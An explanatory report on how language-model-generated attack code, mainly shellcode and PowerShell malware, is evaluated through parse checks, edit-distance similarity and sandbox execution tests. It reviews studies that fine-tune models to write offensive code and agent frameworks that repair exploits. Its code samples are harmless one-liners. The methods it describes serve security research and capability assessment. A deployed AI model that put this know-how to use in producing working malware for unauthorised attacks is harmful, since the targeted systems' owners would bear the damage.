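# How LLM-generated attack code is measured: parse checks, similarity to reference code, and execution tests

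## What is being measured, and against what

Offensive code is software for attacking a computer system. Criminals write it, and so do security testers working with the system owner's permission. Writing it takes time and expertise, and for several years researchers have been training language models to generate it from descriptions in plain English. Testers and defenders both need a way to tell good output from bad, testers to judge whether such models would save them labour and defenders to judge what an attacker could get from one.

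Published evaluations mostly report whether the generated code parses (follows the grammar of its language), how closely its text resembles code that an expert wrote for the same purpose, and what happens when it is run in a test environment. Code can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so readers need to know what a measure is sensitive to before they can interpret its scores.

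### The task

The model receives an *intent*, a plain-English description of what the code should do, and writes the code. The output may be a *snippet*, which is one or a few lines that carry out a single operation, or a *full script*, which combines many operations into a program that runs from start to finish. An *exploit* is code that uses a flaw in software to make the software do something its owner never allowed.

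Most of the research is on two kinds of code, shellcode and PowerShell. *Shellcode* is the payload of an exploit, a short low-level program that runs once the attacker has got in through a flaw. *PowerShell* is the command language that comes with Windows. Administrators use it to automate their work, and attackers favour it because they can reach the system's own services without bringing an executable file, which makes them harder to detect.

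Each intent in the test data is paired with a *reference*, which is expert-written code that does what the intent describes. Many papers call it the "ground truth", although there is seldom only one correct answer. For example, a PowerShell reference for the intent "save the current date in the file date.txt" could be `Set-Content date.txt (Get-Date)`, but `Get-Date > date.txt` also works and looks quite different. Researchers usually collect existing code first and then find or write a description of it, so the reference may contain a file name or an option that the intent never mentions and that no model could predict.

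### Why evaluators want automatic measures

The obvious way to judge the output is to read it. In *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* (Liguori, Improta and colleagues, 2022), a reviewer reads the code and scores its *semantic correctness* as 1 if it does what the intent asks and 0 if it does not. The reviewer compares the code with the intent, not with the reference code, so an unusual but sound solution still scores 1. The paper treats this judgement as the standard that any automatic measure should approximate.

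Manual review is slow. The team held back a tenth of its data for testing, which left roughly 1,900 snippets to read for each of two models, or some 3,850 in total. Because reviewers get tired, miss small errors, and read the same code differently depending on their experience, several authors judged the snippets independently and then discussed the cases where they disagreed.

Human review also has to be repeated whenever the model changes. *The Power of Words* (Liguori, Marescalco and colleagues, 2024) compared three models, each with and without extra preparatory training and after three different lengths of final training, for a total of 18 versions. With about 113 test commands per version, a full human review would have meant reading about 2,000 commands. The team used automatic scores instead because they considered human evaluation impractical at scale.

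Researchers who study ordinary programming can also use unit tests, which are small programs that call the generated code and check its answer. Someone has to write these tests by hand, which Liguori and colleagues consider often unfeasible for large amounts of generated code. Attack code is even harder to test, because a proper test needs a machine to attack, in a known state and with the right software installed.

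### Five levels of "works"

When people say that generated code works, they may mean any of five things. The table illustrates each with the date example. Each line in the last column fails the requirement in its own row but meets all the requirements in the rows above.

| Level | What has to be true | An attempt that fails here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The code parses | `Set-Content date.txt (Get-Date` lacks its closing bracket |
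| 2 | It runs without error | `Set-Contents date.txt (Get-Date)` calls a command that does not exist |
| 3 | It behaves like the reference | `Set-Content data.txt (Get-Date)` creates the wrong file |
| 4 | It has the intended effect in a test environment | `Set-Content date.txt (Get-Location)` creates the right file and puts a folder name in it |
| 5 | It succeeds against a real target | `Set-Content date.txt (Get-Date)`, on a machine where the user may not write to that folder |

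The attempt at level 4 writes the wrong content to a file, but whether that counts as a difference in behaviour depends on what the evaluator records. If the evaluator logs only which files a program creates, this line produces the same log entry as the reference.

The levels are only roughly ordered. Code can do exactly what the intent asks, and so reach level 4, but fail level 3 because it takes a different route from the reference. A script can also report an error in its last line after finishing all the useful work. And if the reference does not work on the test machine, code that fails in the same way will match it perfectly.

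A *parse check* measures only level 1. A *similarity score*, a number from 0 to 1 for how closely the generated text matches the reference, measures none of the levels directly, because computing it involves neither the grammar of the language nor a running program. Evaluators use it as an easily computed substitute for levels 3 and 4. The level an execution test measures depends on the evaluator's rule. Comparing the recorded system events of two programs measures *behavioural overlap*, which is level 3. A *success check*, a rule such as "date.txt now contains today's date", measures level 4. Semantic correctness is a person's prediction, from reading the code, of whether it would meet level 4.

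Any of these measures can give a *false pass*, by accepting code that does not work, or a *false fail*, by rejecting code that does. Both terms are relative to a level. For example, the line that writes to data.txt is a true pass at level 2, but it is a false pass for anyone who treats level 2 as proof of level 4.

### The datasets

The older of the two main collections deals with shellcode, which Liguori and colleagues drew from public exploit databases and code repositories. The assembly part, written in the notation closest to the processor's own instructions, holds 3,715 pairs of intent and code. The Python part holds 15,540 pairs and comes from programs that encode shellcode so that security software does not recognise it. Although the material comes from exploits, the model never has to write a whole one. An assembly snippet averages fewer than five tokens (words or symbols) and a Python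 snippet about twelve. Around a fifth of the assembly intents call for two to five lines of code.

The dataset commonly used for PowerShell contains 1,127 one-line commands, which Liguori and colleagues assembled for their 2024 study. Many come from Atomic Red Team, a public library of small tests that imitate known attacker techniques. Others come from Stockpile and Empire, two frameworks for simulated attacks, and from wikis for security testers. Where a source had no description of a command, or gave only the name of a technique, the team wrote or expanded the description, called the intent, by hand. Intents and commands both average about 16 tokens. Some reference commands still contain unfilled placeholders, which makes it awkward to score generated code against them.

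Bessa, Claro and colleagues (2026), who built RedShell, a PowerShell generator for security testers, judged this set of 1,127 commands too small and too narrow. In *Towards Automated Pentesting with Large Language Models*, they roughly doubled it by adding 1,135 samples from other attack toolkits, public repositories and worked solutions to online training exercises. The additions are weighted towards discovery, the stage at which an intruder finds out which accounts, machines and services exist, which accounts for 476 of them.

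*AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (Pianese, Orbinato and colleagues, 2026) moved from single commands to whole programs with PSStrikes, a dataset of 1,944 samples. It contains the same 1,127 commands plus 817 full malware scripts of up to about 250 lines. Most malware authors disguise their code. To test the writing of malware separately from the disguising, the team removed the disguise, first with existing tools and then by hand, and discarded the 13 of 830 scripts on which this did not fully succeed.

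The intents for these scripts take a different form, with a short summary followed by a list of imperative steps that name the parts of the operating system the code should use. Each step corresponds to one or a few lines of code. Two junior analysts drafted the descriptions with the help of a language model, and more senior colleagues checked them; 87% passed at the first review. This detail makes the evaluation fairer because the model has less to guess. However, a good score then shows only that the model can translate a plan it was given into code, even if it produces 200 working lines.

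The collections overlap a good deal. The 1,127 commands appear in all the PowerShell studies here, so a flaw in that set would affect all of them. The same research group in Naples produced the two studies by Liguori and colleagues and the one by Pianese and colleagues. RedShell comes from Lisbon, but it builds on the Naples data.

### Four studies and their models

The 2022 study by Liguori and colleagues evaluates metrics more than models. To generate code, they trained Seq2Seq, an older type of translation network, and CodeBERT, which had already learned from millions of lines of code in six programming languages. They scored the output with 23 automatic metrics and compared each metric with their own judgments of whether the code was semantically correct. They left out commercial assistants such as ChatGPT, partly because the providers restrict malicious use and partly because neither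 attackers nor defenders would want to reveal their methods to an outside service.

Two years later Liguori and colleagues turned to PowerShell and used all three kinds of measure. They trained CodeT5+ (the version with 220 million parameters), CodeGPT and CodeGen, and compared them with ChatGPT 3.5. They computed four similarity scores and ran a static analyser, a program that inspects code without executing it. Then they executed the generated and reference commands in a virtual Windows 10 machine with its main defences switched off, and compared the system events each produced.

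Bessa and colleagues wanted a generator that a tester could train privately on modest equipment. They chose Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Llama3.1-8B, which have seven to eight billion parameters, and trained each on a single consumer graphics card in under an hour. They compared these with published scores for the earlier models and ChatGPT 3.5, and with new output from DeepSeekChat-V3. Their evaluation used a parse check, five similarity scores and a small functional test. In the functional test, they gave the model ten prompts that together formed a simulated attack and judged by hand whether each resulting command performed its task.

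In the most recent of the four, Pianese and colleagues trained Yi-Coder-9B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, DeepSeek-Coder-7B and a fourth model, with seven billion parameters, which they do not name because its licence forbids generating malicious code even for research. They tested each model at full numerical precision and in a compressed form, which represents an attacker with little hardware. The 236 test samples mix full scripts with one-line commands. After measuring similarity and code quality, they ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine, and compared the detection rules that the generated code and the reference code triggered. Here too, the machine's security mechanisms were disabled. They say they aim to measure what code does once an attacker is already inside, and they do not claim that it would escape detection on a company network, so the result falls well short of level 5.

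All these models are small or old by the standards of 2026. The models trained for these studies have nine billion parameters or fewer where a size is reported, and the commercial systems used for comparison have since had successors. The scores, whether low or high, therefore don't show how well frontier systems would do on the same tasks. The measures themselves behave the same way with newer models. For example, a parse check cannot detect a wrong file name, regardless of who or what wrote the code.

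### Two meanings of "semantic"

These studies use "semantic" in different senses. In the 2022 study, semantic correctness is a human judgement of whether the code does what the intent describes. In the RedShell work, it is a similarity score. The shorter companion paper, *RedShell* by Bessa, Trindade and colleagues (2026), defines it most plainly, as the mean similarity between the generated snippets and the references. "Semantic" consistency with the reference snippets therefore means that the texts resemble each other. The companion paper lists the lack of a functional evaluation as a threat to validity. In the longer paper, Bessa and colleagues concede that neither valid syntax nor similarity guarantees the intended behaviour, which is why they added the ten-prompt test.

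This report uses "semantic correctness" in its 2022 sense and calls any comparison of texts a similarity score, even if the original paper used another name. A similarity score can easily understate or overstate semantic correctness. In assembly, `jz` and `je` are two names for the same conditional jump, so a model that writes one where the reference has the other loses similarity even though the code does the same thing. A model that writes data.txt instead of date.txt gets only one character wrong, but its code fails the task.

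Sometimes the reference code does not do what the intent asks. Liguori and colleagues include one such case among the sample outputs they present as free of errors. The intent asks for a program called DirLister to be started and then stopped after four seconds, but the reference starts and stops a different program, a viewer for passwords saved in web browsers. The model's output matches the reference exactly, so every similarity score would be at or near its maximum. A reviewer who followed the 2022 rule and looked only at the intent and the code would have to mark the output wrong. The intent does not contain the password viewer's name, so the model most likely took it from a very similar command in the training data, though Liguori and colleagues do not discuss the case.

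## Parse checks: whether the code obeys the grammar

In a parse check, the evaluator passes the generated code to a parser, compiler or assembler and records whether that tool accepts it. A model's score is the share of its outputs that are accepted. The check takes a fraction of a second and needs no reference code or test machine. It also never runs the code, which is an advantage when the code is an attack.

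### From text to syntax tree

For example, the parser first splits the line `Set-Content date.txt (Get-Date)` into *tokens*, the smallest units that have a role in the grammar. These are the command name `Set-Content`, the argument `date.txt`, an opening bracket, the command name `Get-Date` and a closing bracket. The parser then arranges the tokens in a *syntax tree*, which records how the parts of the line nest inside one another. The top of this tree is one command with two arguments: the text `date.txt` and a bracketed expression that contains a second command, `Get-Date`.

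The parser returns the tree if the tokens fit the grammar. Otherwise, it returns a parse error with a position and usually a name. For example, if the closing bracket is missing, the parser reaches the end of the text with a bracket still open and reports the missing one.

Parsing does not depend on what the words mean. PowerShell normally treats the first word of a statement as a command name and looks for that command only when the line runs. The misspelt `Set-Contents date.txt (Get-Date)` therefore produces a tree of the same shape as the correct line, and so does the line that writes to data.txt.

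### The tools

Pianese and colleagues checked their scripts with the PowerShell parser itself. The 2024 study by Liguori and colleagues and the RedShell evaluation by Bessa and colleagues both used PSScriptAnalyzer, a code checker that Microsoft maintains. It works from the syntax tree and sorts its messages into four severities. A *ParseError* means that the text is not valid PowerShell. The other three apply to code that parses. An *Error* is a breach of a serious rule, such as the rule against plain-text passwords. A *Warning* points to a habit that may cause trouble later, and *Information* covers minor matters. "Rule violation" is a less misleading name than "Error", because code with an Error usually still runs.

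For the shellcode data, Liguori and colleagues used the Netwide Assembler (NASM) to check the assembly snippets and `py_compile`, a module in Python's standard library, to check the Python ones. Both tools check somewhat more than grammar. NASM must translate every instruction into machine code, so it rejects `mov eax, bl`, which tries to copy an 8-bit register into a 32-bit one. It also rejects a jump to a label that does not exist. `py_compile` translates Python into the interpreter's internal code and rejects a `break` outside a loop.

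Compilers for some other languages also check names. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, a 2026 study of model-written changes to open-source projects, found that generated code often failed to compile because it used undeclared functions, variables or data fields. Python and PowerShell look up most names at run time, so a parse check in those languages misses this mistake.

### How much generated code parses

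| Study | Test material | Outputs free of parse errors |
|---|---|---|
| Liguori and colleagues, 2024 | One-line commands | CodeT5+ 91.15%, ChatGPT 3.5 95.58%, CodeGPT and CodeGen 98.23% |
| Bessa and colleagues | One-line commands | Over 90%, with Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder above 95% |
| Pianese and colleagues, full precision | Full scripts and one-line commands | Unnamed model 78.8%, Yi-Coder 84.7%, Qwen2.5-Coder 86.8%, DeepSeek-Coder 93.4% |

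The 2024 figures are based on 113 test commands, so each command accounts for almost one percentage point. CodeT5+ produced ten commands with parse errors, ChatGPT 3.5 produced five, and CodeGPT and CodeGen produced two each. Three of the expert-written references (2.65%) also had parse errors, so CodeGPT and CodeGen did better on this measure than the code they were meant to imitate.

Some references fail because they contain unfilled placeholders. In `Get-Content <file>`, for example, `<file>` stands for a file name that the reader should fill in, but PowerShell treats `<` and `>` as redirection operators. The line causes two parse errors because PowerShell does not support `<` and requires the name of an output file after `>`.

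To allow for this, Liguori and colleagues reported two figures. *Single syntax accuracy* is the share of generated commands without parse errors. *Comparative syntax accuracy* ignores parse errors that a generated command shares with its reference, as well as the two error types that placeholders cause. The adjustment made little difference. CodeT5+ rose to 92.04% and ChatGPT 3.5 to 96.46%, a gain of one command each, and the other two models did not change. Whether the excused command should count as correct depends on who will use it, since a tester can fill in the file name by hand but a program that runs the output directly will get an error.

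A full script fails to parse if even one line has an error, so longer scripts parse less often even when the error rate per line is the same. If each line had an independent one in a thousand chance of a parse error, about 99.9% of one-line commands would parse, but only about 82% of 200-line scripts. The lower scores in the study by Pianese and colleagues therefore don't show that their models are worse at writing PowerShell.

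Long scripts also run into output length limits. For three of the four models, the most common errors were a missing closing curly bracket and an "unexpected token". Pianese and colleagues attribute both to output that stopped before the end of a block. The missing bracket fits that explanation well, but the unexpected token is weaker evidence because it is a general-purpose message and was also the most frequent parse error in RedShell's one-line commands, where there is much less to cut off. A truncated script should fail the parse check because it won't run, but raising the output limit may fix the problem without a better model.

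### Why warnings say little about function

All three PowerShell studies report PSScriptAnalyzer's warnings, which look like a finer measure of quality. In the 2024 study, 30% to 36% of the generated commands that parsed drew at least one warning, compared with 39% of the references. Pianese and colleagues counted messages of every severity and found at least one in 56% to 58% of the full-precision output, compared with 61% of the real malware. They found no Error-level rule violations in either.

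The rules explain why working malware does no better. They come from the PowerShell team and its user community, and many exist to keep administrators' scripts readable and easy to maintain. RedShell's output drew two warnings most often. One is for *aliases*, which are short names for commands. `gc date.txt` and `Get-Content date.txt` do the same thing, but only the first draws a warning. The other is for `Invoke-Expression`, which runs text as code. The command is risky in an administrator's script because someone else might control the text, but attackers often want to run text as code. The most common rule violation by RedShell's models was writing a computer's name directly into the code, which is hardly a defect when the code is meant for one particular computer.

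A model trained on such code reproduces its style. Pianese and colleagues suggest that the generated scripts are slightly tidier because the models had already been trained on a lot of ordinary code. The warnings describe style and don't show whether the code works, since a harmless alias triggers a warning but a wrong file name doesn't. Bessa and colleagues take the warnings as a sign that their models can generate potentially unsafe code, but this is doubtful because one of the two most common warnings is about abbreviations.

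### False passes

PowerShell's grammar is so permissive that plain English often parses without error. Suppose a model repeats the intent instead of writing code and outputs `save the current date in the file date.txt`. The parser reads this as a command called `save` with seven arguments and reports no error. PowerShell reports that the command doesn't exist only when someone runs the line. An apostrophe in the sentence would cause a parse error, because PowerShell would treat it as the start of a quotation that never ends.

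Code in the wrong language can also pass a parse check. Liguori and colleagues found that, before any PowerShell training, their models tended to produce Python when asked for PowerShell. The Python line `import os` is also valid PowerShell syntax, where it parses as a command called `import` with the argument `os`.

Code written for Python 2 can parse in Python 3 and still fail when it runs. In Python 2, `'A'.encode('hex')` returns the text 41, the hexadecimal code for the letter A. In Python 3, the line still compiles because the grammar allows any text between the brackets, but it raises an error when it runs, since `encode` no longer accepts "hex". One of the sample references in the shellcode dataset uses this call, so under Python 3 the expert's code would pass at level 1 and fail at level 2.

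An empty file passes a parse check because it contains nothing that could break a rule. The PowerShell parser, `py_compile` and NASM all accept one. The *null baseline*, meaning the score that an empty or irrelevant script would receive, is therefore 100% for a parse check. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* shows how empty output can distort a comparison between models. Static analysis found 40 and 45 syntax and semantic errors in the output of two models and only one in that of Qwen3-Coder. But Qwen3-Coder had returned empty or partial code for 44 of the changes it was asked to write, so there was less code that could contain errors. Parse rates should therefore be reported with the number of empty outputs.

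### False fails

Sound code can also fail. Besides placeholders, there are three common causes.

A parse check can reject a correct snippet if it is only a fragment of a program. The 2022 study by Liguori and colleagues lists `for bytes in encoder:` as a correct snippet, and it does translate its intent correctly, but `py_compile` rejects it because the loop has no body. `break`, a reference snippet in the same study, fails for a similar reason. Yet Liguori and colleagues report that every snippet they judged correct also compiled. They presumably completed such fragments first, although their description of the tools names only the two compilers. Another team that ran the same tools on the raw snippets would get lower figures.

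Grammar also differs between versions of a language. `print "hello"` is correct in Python 2 and a syntax error in Python 3. `Get-Date && Get-Location`, which runs the second command if the first succeeds, parses in PowerShell 7 but not in version 5.1, which comes with Windows. This matters in practice, as Bessa and colleagues had both 5.1 and 7.5.1 in their test environment. A parse rate means little unless the evaluator states the language version.

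Chat models also complicate parse checks because they often introduce their code with a sentence or enclose it in formatting marks. `py_compile` then rejects the whole output, even if the code itself is valid. The effect is harder to predict with PowerShell, where an introduction like "Here is the code:" parses. Evaluators can strip the extra text before the check or try to prevent it, as Bessa and colleagues did by instructing their models to answer in a single line without explanations.

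### How much a pass is worth

In the 2022 study, reviewers also judged every snippet by hand. Of the snippets they judged wrong, 72% in assembly and 79% in Python still compiled, making them false passes. The table converts the published rates into counts per 100 snippets.

| Per 100 snippets | Assembly | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, and compiles | 53 | 59 |
| Wrong, but compiles | 34 | 32 |
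| Wrong, and does not compile | 13 | 9 |

Every correct snippet compiled, so the probability that a compiling snippet is correct is simply the share of correct snippets divided by the share of compiling ones:

P(correct | compiles) = P(correct) / P(compiles)

Among the snippets that compile, about 61% of those in assembly (0.53 / 0.87) and 65% of those in Python (0.59 / 0.91) are correct. The rates for all snippets are 53% and 59%, so learning that a snippet compiles raises its chance of being correct by eight percentage points in assembly and six in Python. A failure to compile is far more informative, because every snippet that failed in these data was wrong, although that result depends on how the team handled fragments.

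Liguori and colleagues nevertheless recommend a compilation check for models that are already very accurate, because the compilation score agrees perfectly with the human verdict on correct snippets. But a check that accepted everything would agree just as perfectly on those snippets. With a very accurate model, the average compilation score and the average human score will be close because both are near 100%, but an evaluator most needs to find the few remaining mistakes.

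The gap is wider for complete exploits. *PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on deliberately vulnerable web applications, tested nine models on writing exploits for weaknesses described to them. On average, 69% of the exploits ran without syntax errors, but only 26% achieved their purpose. If both figures are shares of all attempts, as the benchmark's formulas define them, about 38% of the syntactically valid exploits worked. Some entries for individual models contradict each other, so the averages are safer to use.

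Many of the exploits failed because of errors that a parser cannot detect. Nearly half of the failed exploits lacked required parameters, but a call with too few parameters is still grammatical. One exploit supplied four where the attack needed twelve. Others referred to files or web addresses that did not exist.

### Filtering, diagnosis and self-repair

The check is still useful for removing unrunnable code before a reviewer reads it or a sandbox executes it. It takes almost no effort and carries no risk. In the 2022 data, it would have removed 28% of the wrong assembly snippets and 21% of the wrong Python ones before reviewers saw them. It also helps diagnose problems. A run of missing closing brackets suggests a length limit, and a sudden drop in the parse rate after a change to a model suggests that the change damaged something.

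A parse check is less useful for comparing *agents*, systems in which a model runs its code, receives the error message and tries again. A parse error is among the easiest faults for an agent to repair, since the message usually gives its position. Several recent systems for writing exploits are agents. *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* (2026) describes Cve2PoC, which has one loop that corrects faults in the code and a second that returns to the plan of attack when those corrections are not enough. The system in *A Multi-Agent Framework for Automated Exploit Generation with Constraint-Guided Comprehension and Reflection* (2026) looks for the cause of each failed run and turns it into a condition that the next version must meet.

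*PentestEval* measured how well such repair works by giving models the error messages from 36 exploits with syntax errors and allowing up to five attempts at each. The models repaired about 60% of them, and a successful repair took two or three attempts on average. If that rate held for all the exploits with syntax errors, the share with valid syntax would rise from 69% to about 88%. The benchmark did not test whether the repaired exploits achieved their purpose, so this gain of almost 20 points would not show that more of the attacks worked.

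A parse check on an agent's final output thus partly measures how many retries the evaluator allowed. The check was still informative for the models in this test, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, because they left about 40% of the faulty exploits unrepaired. Stronger models will probably leave fewer. An agent's first-draft parse rate and the number of repairs those drafts needed are more informative than its final parse rate.

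## Edit distance: counting the characters that differ

Both studies by Liguori and colleagues and the RedShell evaluation use a similarity score based on *edit distance*, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into another. Many papers call it *Levenshtein distance*, after Vladimir Levenshtein, who introduced it in 1965 for codes that correct transmission errors.

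### Computing the distance

The usual algorithm works up from the beginnings of the two texts. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i characters of one text and the first j characters of the other. If one of these beginnings is empty, the distance is the length of the other, so D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j. Every other value D(i, j) is the smallest of three sums, each of which uses a value already known:

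- 1 + D(i−1, j), which deletes a character
- 1 + D(i, j−1), which inserts a character
- c + D(i−1, j−1), which keeps or replaces a character

Here c is 0 if the i-th character of the first text equals the j-th character of the second, and 1 otherwise.

The table below shows `jz` changed to `jnz`. In assembly, `jz` jumps to another place in the program if the last result was zero, and `jnz` jumps if it was not.

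| | (empty) | j | n | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| j | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| z | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first row and column hold the starting values. The cell in the bottom right corner compares the complete texts. Reaching it from above gives 2 + 1 = 3, and reaching it from the left gives 1 + 1 = 2. The diagonal step adds 0 because both texts end in z, which gives 1 + 0 = 1. The distance is the smallest of these values, 1, which counts the inserted n.

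The number of cells is roughly the product of the two lengths. Two scripts of 1,000 characters need about a million cells, which a computer fills in well under a second.

### From a count to a score

Ten edits are a lot for a one-line command and very few for a long script, so evaluators usually convert the count into a score between 0 and 1:

similarity = 1 − distance / length of the longer text

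*Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models* (2022) and *Analyzing the Instability of Large Language Models in Automated Bug Injection* (2025) both give this formula. *When Are Names Similar Or the Same?* (2022) explains that the denominator should be the length of the longer text because the distance can exceed the length of the shorter text but never that of the longer one, so the score cannot fall below 0.

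If the reference is `jz`, the opposite instruction, `jnz`, scores 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The equivalent instruction, `je`, scores only 1 − 1/2, or 0.50.

Papers often call the converted score "edit distance" too, which can confuse readers because a high distance is bad and a high similarity is good. Liguori et al. and Bessa et al. both compute the distance with pylcs, a free Python package. In the examples on the package's page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, the function returns the raw count, which is 1 for `aaa` and `aba`. Both groups therefore had to convert it themselves.

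Liguori and colleagues define edit distance as a number of operations but give it a range from 0 to 1, with higher scores for smaller distances. In the same entry, Bessa and colleagues describe both a raw count, where 0 means a perfect match, and a normalised score, where 0 means a complete mismatch. Neither group gives its formula. RedShell's averages are on the normalised scale, so 50% is a similarity score, not a count of edits.

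Examples that Liguori and colleagues published in 2022 can be used to check the formula. In one pair, both snippets copy the contents of the register EAX into EDX, one directly with `mov edx, eax` and the other through the stack with `push eax` and `pop edx`. If the dataset's line separator (a backslash and an n, with a space on each side) joins the two stack instructions, the distance is 13 and the longer text has 19 characters. The score is then 1 − 13/19 = 0.316, and they report 0.31. They appear to cut off decimals instead of rounding, since they also print two thirds as 0.66. Dividing by the reference's 12 characters would have given a negative score.

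### Wrong code with high scores, right code with low ones

In another of the 2022 examples, the intent is to check whether a count modulo 2 is different from zero, meaning the count is odd. The reference is `if count % 2 != 0:`, and the model might write `if count % 2 == 0:`. Both lines have 18 characters and differ in one, so the score is 1 − 1/18, or 0.94. But the second line checks whether the count is even, so a program that contains it will do the opposite of what its author wanted.

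The reverse happens with PowerShell's command for listing files. `Get-ChildItem -Recurse` lists everything in a folder and its subfolders, and `gci -Recurse` is the same command written with an alias. The first line has 22 characters and the second has 12, so turning the second into the first takes at least ten insertions. Two more edits capitalise the g and c, for a distance of 12 and a score of 1 − 12/22, or 0.45. PowerShell ignores capitalisation in command names, so an evaluator could reasonably convert both lines to lower case first, but this would raise the score only to 0.55.

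The table adds the other published pairs.

| Intent | Generated code compared with the reference | Does the same thing? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear register EDX and put 5 in its lowest byte | Puts the 5 in a different register, BL instead of DL | No | 0.96 |
| Check whether a count is odd | Checks whether it is even | No | 0.94 |
| Compare two strings | Makes the comparison in another way | Yes | 0.47 |
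| List files in all subfolders | Uses the alias `gci` | Yes | 0.45 |
| Copy EAX into EDX | Goes through the stack | Yes | 0.31 |

No pass mark can sort these five pairs correctly, because any mark low enough to accept the three equivalent versions also accepts the two wrong ones.

Some researchers use edit distance to estimate how much work the output needs to repair, rather than whether it is correct. *Automated Customization of LLMs for Enterprise Code Repositories Using Semantic Scopes* (2026) describes the distance as directly correlated with the effort needed to turn a prediction into the desired solution, and *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models* treats the normalised score as a proxy for effort. This claim is more modest and suits a tester who will edit the code by hand. However, edit distance leaves out the time needed to find the fault.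 Changing `==` to `!=` changes one character, but a tester may need several minutes to notice that the line is wrong. The distance can also overestimate the work, as with the `gci` line, which is 12 edits from its reference but needs no repair.

### The effect of length

Suppose a model gets one digit wrong in the network address that a script has to contact. In the one-line command `Test-Connection 192.0.2.10`, which checks whether a computer responds, the mistake lowers the score to 0.96. In a script of 1,000 characters, the score is 0.999, which a table with two decimals shows as 1.00. Either script may be useless because it contacts the wrong computer. A wrong digit in a comment would lower the score by the same amount without changing what the script does.

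In short texts, by contrast, a one-character error can lower the score sharply. If the reference is `gci` and the model writes `gi`, the missing letter lowers the score to 0.67. In a test set that mixes one-line commands with full scripts, the same mistake can therefore lower the score by a third in one sample and by a thousandth in another.

The distance is also never smaller than the difference between the two lengths, so the score cannot exceed the shorter length divided by the longer. A script that matches the reference exactly but is cut off nine tenths of the way through, because the model ran out of output space, scores 0.90 even if it no longer parses.

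Extra text also lowers the score. In one RedShell example, reported by Bessa and colleagues, the model reproduced the full reference command but scored 0.55 because it added an instruction to save the result in a file. Comments lower the score too, although PowerShell ignores them. `Get-Date # current date` scores 0.35 against the reference `Get-Date` because 15 of its 23 characters are additions. Evaluators can avoid this by removing comments from both texts before comparing them.

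*Automated Customization of LLMs for Enterprise Code Repositories Using Semantic Scopes* separates overlong output from wrong output by reporting two distances. The full distance compares the whole prediction with the reference. For the optimal distance, the evaluator cuts the prediction at every point and keeps the beginning that is closest to the reference. The commented line has a full distance of 15 and an optimal distance of 0. But the optimal distance can hide a serious fault. If the model writes the correct command for saving the date in date.txt and then adds `; Remove-Item date.txt`, the optimal distance is still 0, although the added command deletes the file.

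### Names, line order and placeholders

Programmers can name most variables freely, but a different name adds to the distance every time it appears. For example, `$d = Get-Date; Set-Content date.txt $d` stores the date in a variable called `$d` and writes it to a file. If the model calls the variable `$today` instead, the line works equally well, but the score falls to 0.83.

The order of independent lines has a larger effect. A script that collects the date and the current folder can run `Get-Date` and `Get-Location` in either order, but the two versions score only 0.43 against each other. Edit distance has no operation for moving a line, so swapping two lines counts as changing the characters in both places.

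Scores also depend on how the researchers prepare the text. In the 2022 study, Liguori and colleagues replaced specific values and names in each intent with numbered placeholders such as `var0` and `var1` before giving it to the model. After the model produced its code, a program put the originals back before the team computed the scores. The model therefore didn't have to copy long names or numbers. Names that the program restores correctly add matching characters, which can make a mistake elsewhere in the line look smaller.

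Putting the values back can also make a mistake look bigger. Suppose a model is asked to copy date.txt to archive.txt and swaps the two placeholders. Before the values are put back, `Copy-Item var1 var0` scores 0.89 against `Copy-Item var0 var1`. Afterwards, `Copy-Item archive.txt date.txt` scores 0.60 against `Copy-Item date.txt archive.txt`. Studies that score at different stages can therefore report different results for equally good models.

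### Results for PowerShell

In the 2024 study, Liguori and colleagues measured how the score changes with *fine-tuning*, which is further training of an existing model on examples of the task. They tested each model before fine-tuning and after 3, 10 and 30 passes through the training examples. The table gives the mean edit-distance similarity for the models that had no additional training on general PowerShell code.

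| Passes through the training examples | CodeT5+ | CodeGPT | CodeGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.87% | 12.31% | 7.58% |
| 3 | 35.11% | 40.71% | 47.68% |
| 10 | 46.72% | 46.39% | 50.52% |
| 30 | 50.92% | 50.17% | 47.53% |

With the additional training on general PowerShell, scores ranged from 6.96% to 15.67% before fine-tuning and were between 48% and 51% after 30 passes. CodeT5+ had the best score in the study, 50.92%.

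Most of the improvement came in the first three passes. Some of it may be stylistic, because a model that has learned which spellings the dataset prefers will match the reference more closely even if its commands work no better. Conversely, one sample output lost points for an equivalent command because the model wrote out the full names of two options that the reference abbreviates.

RedShell scored slightly higher. Bessa and colleagues report an average similarity above 50%, and the thesis behind the project gives 0.5613 for its best model, Qwen2.5-Coder. Its lead of about five points over CodeT5+ is suggestive but not large for a test of 113 commands. If individual scores have a standard deviation of about 30 points, which is plausible for scores spread over most of the range, the mean has a standard error of almost three points. Doubling the training data left the edit-distance score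 nearly unchanged, although the model then reproduced more references exactly.

The scores of irrelevant text give a baseline for these figures. An empty script scores 0, although it passes a parse check. Two unrelated texts nearly always score above 0 because they have some characters in the same order. *Assessing evaluation procedures for individual researchers* (2015), a study of academic assessment in Italy, compared part of the United States Declaration of Independence with an equally long part of Dante's *Divine Comedy*. The normalised distance was below 0.8, so the similarity was above 0.2. Random sequences of characters had a similarity of about 0.1.

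The models without fine-tuning therefore scored no better than unrelated text. They may have scored lower than English does against Italian because their output differed in length from the references. The baseline is probably higher for PowerShell than for prose because many commands share words and punctuation. `Get-Process`, which lists running programs, and `Get-Service`, which lists background services, score 0.45 against each other, as high as `gci -Recurse` scores against its exact equivalent. An evaluator could find the baseline for a test set by scoring one fixed command against every reference.

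### What a mean of 50% can hide

A mean similarity of 50% doesn't show how many commands work or how much of each one is right. Suppose a model answers 100 intents. If it copies the reference in 50 cases and returns nothing in the other 50, the mean is 50% and half the commands are correct. If it writes only the first half of every reference, the mean is also 50%, but probably none of the commands work. If it always finds an equivalent command that shares half its characters with the reference, the mean is still 50%, and all of the commands work.

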